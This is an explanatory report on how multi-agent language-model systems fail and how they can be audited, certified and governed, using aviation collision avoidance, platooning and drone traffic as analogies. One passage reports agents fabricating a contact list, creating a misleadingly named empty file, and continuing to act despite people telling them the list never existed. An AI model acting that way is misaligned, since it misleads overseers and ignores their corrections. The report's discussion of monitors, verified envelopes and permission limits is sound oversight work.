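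MAST also comes from systems whose agents share a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise when agents keep information private, which is closer to how a supplier and a customer work. For example, an agent may not discover that another has the skill it needs.

### Finding the agent and the step

Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent caused a failure and at which step. The usual definition is counterfactual. The decisive step is

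t* = the earliest step t such that correcting t would have turned the failure into a success

with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adapt. Suppose the Analyst enters 10,000 euros instead of 1,000, the Checker approves the amount, and the Payer sends it. Correcting either the Analyst or the Checker would have prevented the wrong payment, so the definition picks the Analyst, who acted first. The company might reasonably blame the Checker, whose job was to catch such errors. Annotators face similar choices, and many failures have more than one defensible answer.

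An error may surface long after it began. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an agent retrieves outdated data at step 2. Other agents use the data correctly at steps 6, 9 and 13, and the contradiction appears only at step 18. A method that follows the order of events may blame step 18 instead of step 2. Errors can also arise when one agent passes a correct result to another. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent reads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer.

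*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a failure to the responsible agent and step, built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, instead trained a small model on 3,208 labelled failures. It represents a run as two graphs, one of steps and one of agents, and passes information between them, so that it judges each step in light of what the same agent did elsewhere. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) tests attribution on 1,140 long runs that people had labelled. The results show how much the choice of test matters:

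| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| ASCon | 790 failures from the same collection as its training data | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| ASCon | Who&When, without further training | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Who&When | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's predictions | Who&When | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Best method reported | *LongRCA Bench* | – | 24.1% |

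ASCon lost most of its advantage on unfamiliar systems, but its predictions nearly doubled the step accuracy of a much larger language model. The combination still missed the decisive step more often than it found it. Much of the difficulty seems to come from having several agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests on a newer benchmark because methods already got nearly all of them right.

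The benchmark *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs. Its developers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly and then insert one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep only the cases in which the error turns success into failure, so they know what caused each failure. But inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those agents make on their own.

### What attribution scores can hide

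Identifying the agent that caused a failure is much easier than explaining the failure, because a run may involve only a few agents. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of cases in one part of the Who&When benchmark, but the right step in only 6.9%. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

Step accuracy can mislead too. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and the labelling convention then puts the decisive step at or near the end. When they replayed the runs, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those 66 this rule did about as well as chance. A method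 that scores 70% may therefore have learned nothing about failures, so developers should report how much it improves on such simple rules.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers can't tell from a log whether an event caused a failure or just happened in the same run. They want researchers to restore the state before the suspected cause, change only that cause, and continue the run. The company could restore the state just before the Checker's decision, correct the Analyst's amount, and let the Checker decide again. Because a hosted model may answer differently each time, the company would need to run many continuations with the correction and many without it. If wrong payments fell from 60 in 100 without the correction to 5 in 100 with it, the company would have good evidence that the wrong amount helped cause them.

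Such experiments are expensive, so companies will probably keep using language models to read logs. Access to the right tools can make these models much better judges. *Verifying the Verifiers* gave a judge based on GPT-5.2 Codex a sandbox where it could run code and tests. Its agreement with people (kappa 0.833) was almost as high as their agreement with one another. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task.

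Guo and colleagues found that telling a judge which steps depended on which gave mixed results. Accuracy improved more consistently, by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, when they added an assessment of whether each agent had used its source correctly. Even with a record of which agent used which message, such as the Dynamic Interaction Graph, a company would still need to examine how each agent used the message.

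### How much of this is due to ad hoc design

An explicit protocol would solve some of these problems and leave others as they are:

| Problem | Would an explicit protocol fix it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows which step should come first | Yes, the protocol states the order |
| Two agents each assume that the other checks the amount | Yes, if the protocol assigns the task |
| Agents keep returning an invoice | Yes, if the protocol limits returns |
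| Messages arrive in a different order | Only where the protocol requires one order |
| The provider updates the model | No |
| Sampling or rounding changes an answer | No |
| A tool returns new data | No |
| An agent misreads a correct message | No |

The evidence fits this division. Checking protocols reduced deadlocks and livelocks in Xia and colleagues' experiment, and system design changes improved results by 9.4% and 15.6% in the MAST study. But *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in a clearly structured system, where agents made a forecast in a fixed sequence and the later ones stated a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

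These experiments measured success but did not test whether a second laboratory would get the same result. Publication and control over the model may matter more for replication than a formal specification. An ad hoc system with published code, an open model and fixed software versions could be easier to rerun than a formally specified one whose hosted model no longer exists. A formal protocol is more useful when another team wants to build the system independently. With only the original code, the team can't tell whether a strange retry rule is essential or accidental. If the protocol separates requirements from incidental details, the team can change the details and see whether the result still holds.

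### When ad hoc design makes sense

Developers often don't know at the start which agents a task needs. Someone still testing whether a language model can read invoices would waste time specifying a payment protocol first. Anthropic's guidance, as Ge and colleagues describe it, is to try a single model call before anything more complicated. Developers can use a predefined workflow when they know the subtasks, and let an agent choose the next step when the subtasks depend on what it finds.

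Claude Research, Anthropic's system for answering open-ended questions, is of the second kind. A lead agent divides the search among several others as it learns more, which a fixed list of steps would prevent. Flexibility also helps when a tool fails unexpectedly. The mediator in Xia and colleagues' tests couldn't handle such failures.

This flexibility made Claude Research hard to diagnose at first. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find, and the developers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until they added tracing. So developers can let an agent choose its own steps and still trace its failures, as long as the software records those steps. Skipping a protocol also saves less time now that systems like TraceFix can draft and check one. A protocol seems worth the effort even in an early version of a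 system for actions such as payments, where a mistake is hard to undo.

### What a replicable report should publish

*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) is a useful model. Its developers published the code, prompts, agent roles and workflows, together with files that record the model, task, hardware and repetition number for each run. For a system of several agents, a report needs at least:

1. The exact model version, provider, sampling settings and dates of the runs, with the weights or a link to them if the model is open.
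2. Every prompt as the model received it, including text that the framework added.
3. The code and the versions of all software it uses, with time limits, retry rules and other defaults written out.
4. The tools, their responses during the runs, and the contents of each agent's memory at the start.
5. The rules for which agent acts when, and the order in which messages actually arrived.
6. Complete logs of all runs, including failed and excluded ones, and enough saved state to restart from important decisions.
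7. The number of different tasks and of repetitions per task, the result of each run, and confidence intervals.
8. The method for attributing failures, its gain over simple rules such as naming the last step, and whether anyone confirmed the causes by rerunning the agents.

A mechanism card could also list the system's formal guarantees. Some logs will contain customers' invoices or trade secrets, so a company may have to publish synthetic cases and let an independent auditor see the originals. If the provider withdraws the model, nobody can rerun the agents, but others can still use the logs to check the analysis.

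## How has cooperation between machines been certified before?

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a system meets a required standard, so others are obliged to accept it. Published code and logs let outsiders check what a company reports about its agents, but they don't create that obligation. Aviation authorities have long certified aircraft systems that coordinate with one another, and some are starting to use automated tests to approve drone traffic services. Researchers have also verified software for vehicles that drive in convoys, though not as a certified product.

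### How two aircraft agree which one climbs

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of an imminent collision and issues a resolution advisory, which is a recommendation to climb or descend. It is the last layer of protection if flight planning and air traffic control have failed. Large US airliners have had to carry it since 1993.

Each aircraft has a transponder, a radio that sends and answers automatic messages, with its own 24-bit address. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in a booklet on SKYbrary how two such aircraft coordinate:

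1. The first aircraft to detect the threat projects both flight paths and normally picks the direction, up or down, that gives more vertical separation.
2. Once a second, it sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same direction. If it has chosen to climb, the message means "do not climb".
3. The other aircraft checks for such a message before choosing, and picks the opposite direction. It works out for itself how fast to descend.

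Occasionally both aircraft detect the threat at once and both select a climb before either message arrives. The aircraft with the higher address then switches to a descent. Dining philosophers avoid deadlock in a similar way when they pick up their forks in a fixed order, because an order agreed in advance settles the conflict without negotiation.

Coordination makes TCAS much more effective. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which TCAS reduced the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and their pilots followed the advisories.

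### The evidence that regulators accepted

TCAS chooses advisories with a large set of hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of scores for each possible advisory in each situation. Developers compute the scores by working backwards from a possible collision, with a large penalty for a collision and small ones for disturbing the pilots. The software adds a large penalty to every advisory that conflicts with the other aircraft's message.

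The developers tested ACAS X mainly in simulated encounters, which they generated from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main safety measure is

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

Testers also flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, and then used the system on ordinary flights for nine months. These flights showed that the alerts and the tracking of other aircraft needed changes.

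Several bodies then reviewed the evidence. Two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published requirements that include the decision logic as computer code. Aviation authorities approve each manufacturer's equipment and its installation in a type of aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization admitted the system in 2022 on the basis of extensive evaluations, including simulations, according to its *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*. A European Union (2025) regulation now requires large turbine aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS.

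### What the proofs about ACAS X cover

Simulations can miss rare geometries, so researchers also looked for a proof. They couldn't verify the table directly, because it gives rise to at least half a trillion cases. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead worked out in which situations an advisory is safe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their first theorem, which in simplified notation is:

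(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); accelerate; move)*] no collision

- init: some basic conditions, for example that certain constants aren't negative.
- L: the current advisory will keep the aircraft safe for as long as the pilot follows it.
- advisory; ?L: the system issues a new advisory, which must pass the test L.
- ∪ skip: or the system keeps the current advisory.
- accelerate; move: the pilot responds, and both aircraft fly on.
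- [( … )*]: the result holds after any number of these rounds, whatever choices were available in them.

Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot is usually assumed to react within five seconds and then accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches its climb rate 3.1 seconds later, after gaining 39 feet, and takes another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 feet of the required 100-foot vertical separation. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally for the first 10.6 seconds. If they approach at 1,500 feet per second, they must start about 16,300 feet apart.

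This calculation, like the original proof, assumes that the other aircraft flies straight on. If both aircraft climbed at the same rate, they would stay at the same altitude and collide, even though each advisory would have been safe by itself. The coordination messages are meant to prevent this, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed the assumption by treating the encounter as a game. They proved that one aircraft can always avoid the other, whatever the other does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

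Jeannin and colleagues also compared their safe situations with the advisories of an ACAS X version then in development, and found cases where the two conflicted. Such a conflict doesn't always mean a collision would follow, because the first theorem requires an advisory to remain safe without later correction, while the real system can issue another one. They therefore extended the proof to sequences of advisories.

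*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports a simulated collision involving a neural network that approximated the table of an early prototype for drones. The network kept advising a right turn during the final seconds, when a different advisory would probably have avoided the collision. The other aircraft was flying at about 710 knots. The final standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), so this example doesn't show that the certified system is unsafe. Researchers also use an open-source version for verification that fixes the other aircraft's speed at about 118 knots, so proofs about it provide little evidence about faster aircraft.

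### What the protocol left out at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had working TCAS equipment, which gave them compatible advisories. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
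| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, while the controller is busy on another channel |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too.

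The designers had assumed that no crew would manoeuvre against an advisory, but the rules for crews didn't ensure this. The Tupolev's flight manual put the controller's instructions first, while the Boeing operator's manual put TCAS first. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), lists incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes, along with the air traffic control company letting one controller work alone at night.

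A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two airliners over Japan 17 months earlier. Procedures now give TCAS priority over the controller. Version 7.1 of the TCAS software, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated for the FAA, also improves the logic for reversing advisories, including when two aircraft descend together because one crew isn't following its advisory.

### Verifying vehicles in a platoon

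In a platoon, a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow automatically at short distances. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified software for joining and leaving one. A vehicle joins in the middle as follows:

1. It asks the leader for a particular position.
2. If the platoon has room, the leader tells the vehicle behind that position to open a gap of about 17 metres.
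3. Once the gap is open, the leader agrees to the request.
4. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand.
5. Automatic speed control brings the vehicle within 20 metres of the one in front, and automatic steering then takes over.
6. The vehicle reports that it has joined, and the leader has the gap reduced to about 5 metres.

The researchers wrote the decision-making program in Gwendolen, a language in which an agent's goals and beliefs are explicit data. They could therefore check requirements such as this one, in simplified notation:

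□(wants(join) ∧ ¬believes(agreement)) → □¬does(change lane)

Researchers proved that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes the leader has agreed. They also proved that a vehicle never switches on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front, and never switches off automatic speed control unless it believes the leader has let it leave.

A model checker called AJPF examined the actual program, but it took about 12 hours for a single agent and couldn't handle deadlines. To check timing, the researchers used Uppaal, a model checker for transition systems with clocks. They modelled a leader and three vehicles, reducing each agent to the messages it sends and receives. Uppaal took less than three seconds to verify that the leader agrees only after the gap has opened, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

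Kamali and colleagues proved that the two results can be combined. The proof relies on AJPF having checked each agent against surroundings that could respond at any time, which covers everything the real surroundings can do. It also depends on no single requirement mixing beliefs with deadlines, as "the vehicle believes within five seconds that it may join" would.

An earlier verification of vehicle platooning used a hand-built Uppaal model that assumed vehicles always adjust their spacing in time. It also left out procedures for handling delayed messages, because adding them made the AJPF model checker fail to verify anything. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about the space each vehicle needs.

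The team did this research with certification in mind and ran the program in a simulator and on small outdoor robots, but no authority accepted the proofs as grounds for allowing a platoon on the road.

### How competing drone services share flight plans

Drone operators can file flight plans through competing service providers, so each provider needs to know about flights that its rivals handle. Their common standard is F3548-21, ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability*. (ASTM is a standards organisation, and UAS stands for uncrewed aircraft system.)

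A plan states which volume of airspace a drone will use and when. Before filing one, a provider asks a shared discovery service which other plans might overlap with it, then gets the details directly from the providers that filed them. When it files, it must show that it has seen the current version of every relevant plan. If two providers file overlapping plans at almost the same time, the service rejects the second, because that provider hasn't yet seen the first plan. According to API Evangelist's *InterUSS Platform*, no provider owns the registry.

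InterUSS, an open-source project, offers automated tests that check whether a provider's software follows the standard. One test creates plans with different credentials and then attempts an operation without authorisation. According to the Linux Foundation, an aviation authority in Europe can give a new provider access to a test environment and receive a report without anyone coordinating the tests by hand.

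In the Dallas–Fort Worth area, providers first test their software individually and then together. CANSO's *Uncrewed operations have arrived* (2024) describes this as both a means of compliance and industry self-governance. When deciding on approval, the FAA considers the tests along with the risks of each operation and how the applicant will reduce them (Autonomy Global, *Approving UTM Services*).

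Software can get a good report without passing every possible check. In a sample report from InterUSS, many entries read "not tested". The standard concentrates on planning, so passing doesn't show that a drone will avoid an unexpected obstacle. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management* lists priority, negotiation and fairness as topics still to be addressed. Until they are, a provider that files early may have an advantage over one with a more urgent flight.

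### What language-model agents lack

These systems were easier to assess because their machines exchange few kinds of messages and have a limited range of actions. The two aviation systems also have public standards, and aviation authorities know who is responsible for the equipment and control changes to it. Language-model agents usually lack most of these features. One remedy is to surround the agents with a verified envelope, which is ordinary software that permits only actions that meet proven conditions.

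| Feature | Collision avoidance | Typical language-model agents | Does an envelope restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few message types | Messages that rule out a direction | Free text | Yes, for messages that trigger protected actions |
| Public standard | Published logic and performance requirements | Standard formats, but seldom standard meanings | Only if the companies agree on its rules and publish them |
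| Bounded behaviour | A fixed list of advisories | Many possible sequences of tool calls | Yes, for actions that must pass through it |
| Responsible party | An approved manufacturer, an operator and a pilot | Often unclear among model provider, developer and operator | No, this needs a contract or a law |
| Controlled updates | Evaluation and approval before a new version | The provider may change the model at any time | Partly: the proof survives, but the agents' performance may change |

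The theorem about ACAS X shows why an envelope can work. It assumes only that the advisory passes the test L, regardless of how the system chooses it. A neural network could therefore propose the advisories, as long as reliable software applied the test. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues use similar safety conditions to build a controller whose priorities can change while it runs.

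The bank interface could accept a transfer only if the Checker has sent a formal approval, the amount matches an order, the money goes to a registered account, and the day's total stays below 20,000 euros. Engineers could prove that these conditions hold whatever the language models write. An authority could then certify the interface without having to predict what the models will write.

Such a certificate would cover only those conditions. A forged invoice that matches a real order and names a registered account would still pass. The envelope would limit the loss to 20,000 euros a day, but it wouldn't make the Checker better at detecting forged invoices.

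An envelope also needs a safe action to fall back on when it rejects every proposal. A payment can usually be delayed, although this may hurt the supplier. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and Katz and colleagues show that close to a collision there may be no advisory left that would prevent it. The envelope must therefore intervene while a safe action still exists.

With several agents, the conditions must apply to the group. If three Payers each have a separate interface with a 20,000-euro limit, together they can spend 60,000 euros. This is the same problem as with two aircraft that both climb. The company can solve it by having all three interfaces share one running total.

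Finally, people can overrule the envelope from outside, as the controller did at Überlingen. If a finance manager can phone the bank and have a blocked payment released, the company needs a rule about whose decision prevails, and everyone involved must have learned it.

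## What do auditors and regulators need from agents that work together?

Payment agents have no standard comparable to those for collision avoidance systems. A company that uses payment agents will still face auditors, and in some industries it will also need a regulator's permission.

An auditor checks whether the company has done its work properly, while a certifying body decides whether others can rely on the system in future. For the payment agents, an auditor might pick 60 of last year's payments at random and look for a valid approval behind each one. A certifying body would want to know whether any future payment could go out without one. If the Payer has its own bank login but has never misused it, the company would pass the audit but should fail certification. If a manager phones the bank to release blocked payments after the system is certified, the next auditor should find a problem.

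A sample of 60 payments is fairly weak evidence. If 1% of payments had no approval, the sample would include none of them 55% of the time. When agents' records have a fixed format, the auditor can run a monitor over every payment instead.

### Five things both of them need

If the company has paid 10,000 euros into the wrong account, the auditor first has to know which agents took part. If the Analyst used another firm's agent to read the invoice, someone must already have decided whether that agent belongs to the system under examination. Both the auditor and the certifying body therefore need a fixed system boundary.

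Auditors and regulators also need requirements they can trace to evidence. "Check payments carefully" is too vague to test, but "no payment before approval" can be traced to a formula, a model checker's result, and the rule in the bank interface that enforces the requirement. Each of these needs a version number, because a result for version 11 of the protocol is not evidence about version 12.

The auditor then has to reconstruct what happened, including what the Checker received, what it answered, and which model and prompt it used. This is less demanding than rerunning the agents, but even a complete record can contain false statements.

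Somebody must also answer for the mistake, since an agent can't pay compensation or lose a licence. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

Finally, the company needs change control, which means it records, tests and approves changes before they take effect. Without this, the auditor can't tell which system made the payment, and the certifying body can't tell how long its finding will stay valid.

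Ad hoc design makes each of these harder to provide:

| Need | How ad hoc design defeats it | Formal method that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed boundary | Agents find new tools and partners during a run | A declared list of agents and channels, with software that rejects all others |
| Requirements traceable to evidence | The requirement is a sentence in a prompt | A temporal logic formula, with a model-checking result for each version |
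| Reconstructable records | Agents exchange free text, and the framework adds unrecorded instructions | Messages with defined meanings, and a monitor that reads them |
| Responsible party | Each agent's operator assumes that another agent checks the amount | Commitments that name who owes what to whom |
| Change control | One edit to a prompt can change both the order of steps and the agent's judgement | A protocol separate from the prompts, with a new check after every change to it |

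The methods help least with the agents' judgement, which the company still has to test.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act will require much of this evidence for "high-risk" systems, but those duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The main steps are now:

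| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
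| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products that safety law already covers |

In December 2026, a company with payment agents therefore has few duties under the Act. A provider whose agent deals directly with people must generally make sure those people know it is an AI system. That duty does not require the provider to tell another company's agent.

The later dates may not change much for the payment agents either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the stand-alone high-risk uses. But the Act's entry concerns the creditworthiness of individuals, so an agent that checks invoices between companies would probably fall outside it.

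In a lending system, by contrast, a broker's agent might collect documents from loan applicants and a bank's agent might score the applicants. The scoring agent's provider would have to prepare technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, this must give the system's version and explain how it interacts with other AI systems outside it. Under *Article 12*, the agent would have to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The Act also requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

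For most stand-alone uses, including credit assessment, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a system can comply with the Act without an independent body examining or certifying it.

Besides the documentation duty, the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. It also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, and since the 2026 amendment, breaching that duty can lead to fines. But the main duties apply to one system and its provider, so the broker's agent and the bank's agent could each have good documentation even if nobody had tested them together. The logging duty also doesn't require the two companies to use the same case numbers or clocks, so an auditor might be unable to match their records. Companies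 generally have to keep logs for at least six months, but an applicant might complain later than that.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) In an ad hoc system, it would be hard to say whether a new language model or a rewritten prompt counts as a significant change. A company with a written specification could at least show which requirements the change affected.

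The European Union also gave its AI Office stronger powers over systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, developed. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to preserve its data, but it can't recover records that the agents never made.

### What banks, traders, doctors and pilots already have to show

Several industries have older rules that cover some of the five needs in more detail.

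In 2011, US bank supervisors issued SR 11-7, a guidance document on model risk. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, monitor them, and have them challenged by competent people who hadn't built them. It also told banks to consider aggregate risk, including the risk from models that depend on one another or share data and assumptions. This is close to what a group of agents needs, but the guidance defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, so it was a poor fit for a Checker that reads an invoice and writes "approved". A bank would need to check what its supervisor has issued since. A second language model wouldn't automatically count as an independent challenger, because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

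Rules on algorithmic trading deal more directly with machines that belong to competitors. Under an EU regulation from 2017, investment firms must test their algorithms before use, check that they work with the trading venue's systems, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firms don't have to test their algorithms against every rival's, which would be impossible. The venue sees everyone's orders and can halt trading, so it can act on the combined result even if no firm understands it. A platform for electronic invoices could similarly monitor and halt transactions between suppliers' and customers' agents.

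Medical-device law in the United States offers a way to handle planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration, describing the intended changes, how it will test and introduce each one, and what risks they bring. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for the Checker might allow a new language model if the new model catches at least as many forgeries as the old one on a fixed test set and refuses no more genuine invoices. Such a plan works only if the company decides when the model changes. A plan for the customer's Checker also can't cover an update to the supplier's Analyst.

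The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper in 2024 with guidance on machine learning. Applicants have to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that the training data represent them. The guidance is for systems that finish learning before they enter service, and it describes in some detail how a person and an AI system can share a task. Its AI levels aren't designed for a group of AI systems from different developers.

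All four sets of rules assume that an identifiable organisation controls the thing under examination. Trading rules come closest to dealing with several independent machines, by giving duties to whoever runs the shared environment.

### What the agent protocols leave out

Companies could meet some of these needs more easily if the protocols between agents carried the necessary information. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined five protocols to see what they can express. Besides MCP and A2A, they included ACP, in which agents negotiate through messages such as *propose* and *reject*; ANP, which routes messages across a network; and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. The table shows whether the specifications of June 2026 define each of six features:

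| Feature | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: who may join a group, and in what role | no | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Deliberation: structured claims and challenges | no | no | partly | no | no |
| Voting | no | no | no | no | no |
| Keeping minority views in the final record | no | no | no | no | no |
| Passing a decision to a person under stated conditions | no | no | no | no | no |
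| Audit: a log that reveals tampering and allows replay | partly | no | no | no | partly |

Suppose five agents must decide whether a computer system meets a company's security rules. One objects that nobody has shown that the stored data are encrypted, and the other four outvote it. The agents could send the objection and the votes as text over A2A. But the protocol has no field that marks a statement as a challenge or a vote, so standard software couldn't check that every agent voted or that the final report included the objection.

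For the audit log, Kang and Diponegoro's example has each entry contain a fingerprint of the one before:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Finding a different text with the same code is practically impossible. If someone changes entry 5, its fingerprint changes, and so do the fingerprints of all later entries. An auditor who has kept the latest fingerprint can therefore detect the change.

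Some of the ratings are debatable. MCP gets partial credit for audit because it tracks sessions. A2A gets none, although one of its official extensions adds identifiers that link the records of several agents, which would probably be more useful to an auditor than session tracking. MCP also lets a server request input from a person during a task, but Kang and Diponegoro don't count this as escalation because the specification doesn't define when a decision must go to a person.

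They also argue that their six features are necessary and sufficient for governance, which seems too strong. Voting is unnecessary when one Checker decides, and a protocol with all six features could still fail to identify the company responsible for an agent or record which version took part.

These features may not belong in a protocol at all. Kang and Diponegoro deliberately leave out what developers can build on top of a protocol. They note that A2A's extension mechanism could accommodate all six features, but they found that nobody had proposed such an extension. If every company builds its own version instead, an auditor has to learn each one, and a supplier's records may not be compatible with a customer's.

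### When the agents belong to different companies

In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute sort systems by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow common rules, as they might on an invoicing platform. In open environments, agents interact without a common authority. A company can impose a message format on its own agents, agree on one with its partners, or refuse to deal with unknown agents that don't use it.

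Companies can easily misjudge how many owners their system has. The customer may believe that its Checker is corresponding with a person in the supplier's accounts department, when the supplier has handed this work to an agent. The system then has two owners, and the customer's controls cover only its own part.

Reid and colleagues examine four practices that become harder with several agents: attributing an outcome to its causes, authorising actions, overseeing the agents, and evaluating the system. Oversight is mainly a problem of volume. If a company's agents handle 4,000 invoices a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one, one reviewer can check 240 in eight hours, or 6% of them. The company could hire 16 more reviewers to cover the rest, or it could have software check every payment and send people only the unusual ones.

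Evaluating agents one at a time can miss failures that arise from their interactions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an experiment in which an agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had been corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, even though people kept telling them that it had never existed. An auditor who examined only one of these later agents might find its behaviour sensible, because the file did exist.

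The report lists selected risks and possible controls but doesn't recommend policies. It is most useful to a regulator for identifying who could apply each control, which also reveals the risks that nobody is in a position to manage.

Authorisation has received the most detailed technical attention. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to apply existing identity standards, such as OAuth, to agents. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The draft's questions include how to link an agent's action to the person who authorised it, how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody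 can predict what it will do.

Delegation shows why the last question is difficult. Reid and colleagues say that an agent which creates another should generally pass on only a subset of its own permissions:

permissions(new agent) ⊆ permissions(agent that created it)

Suppose the Analyst and the Checker both delegate to the same helper. The Analyst lets it prepare payments, and the Checker lets it approve them. Each has passed on only a permission it had, but the helper can now prepare and approve the same payment. A rule that checks each delegation separately can't detect this. The company would have to check the combined permissions, for example with the coalition formula for separation of duties.

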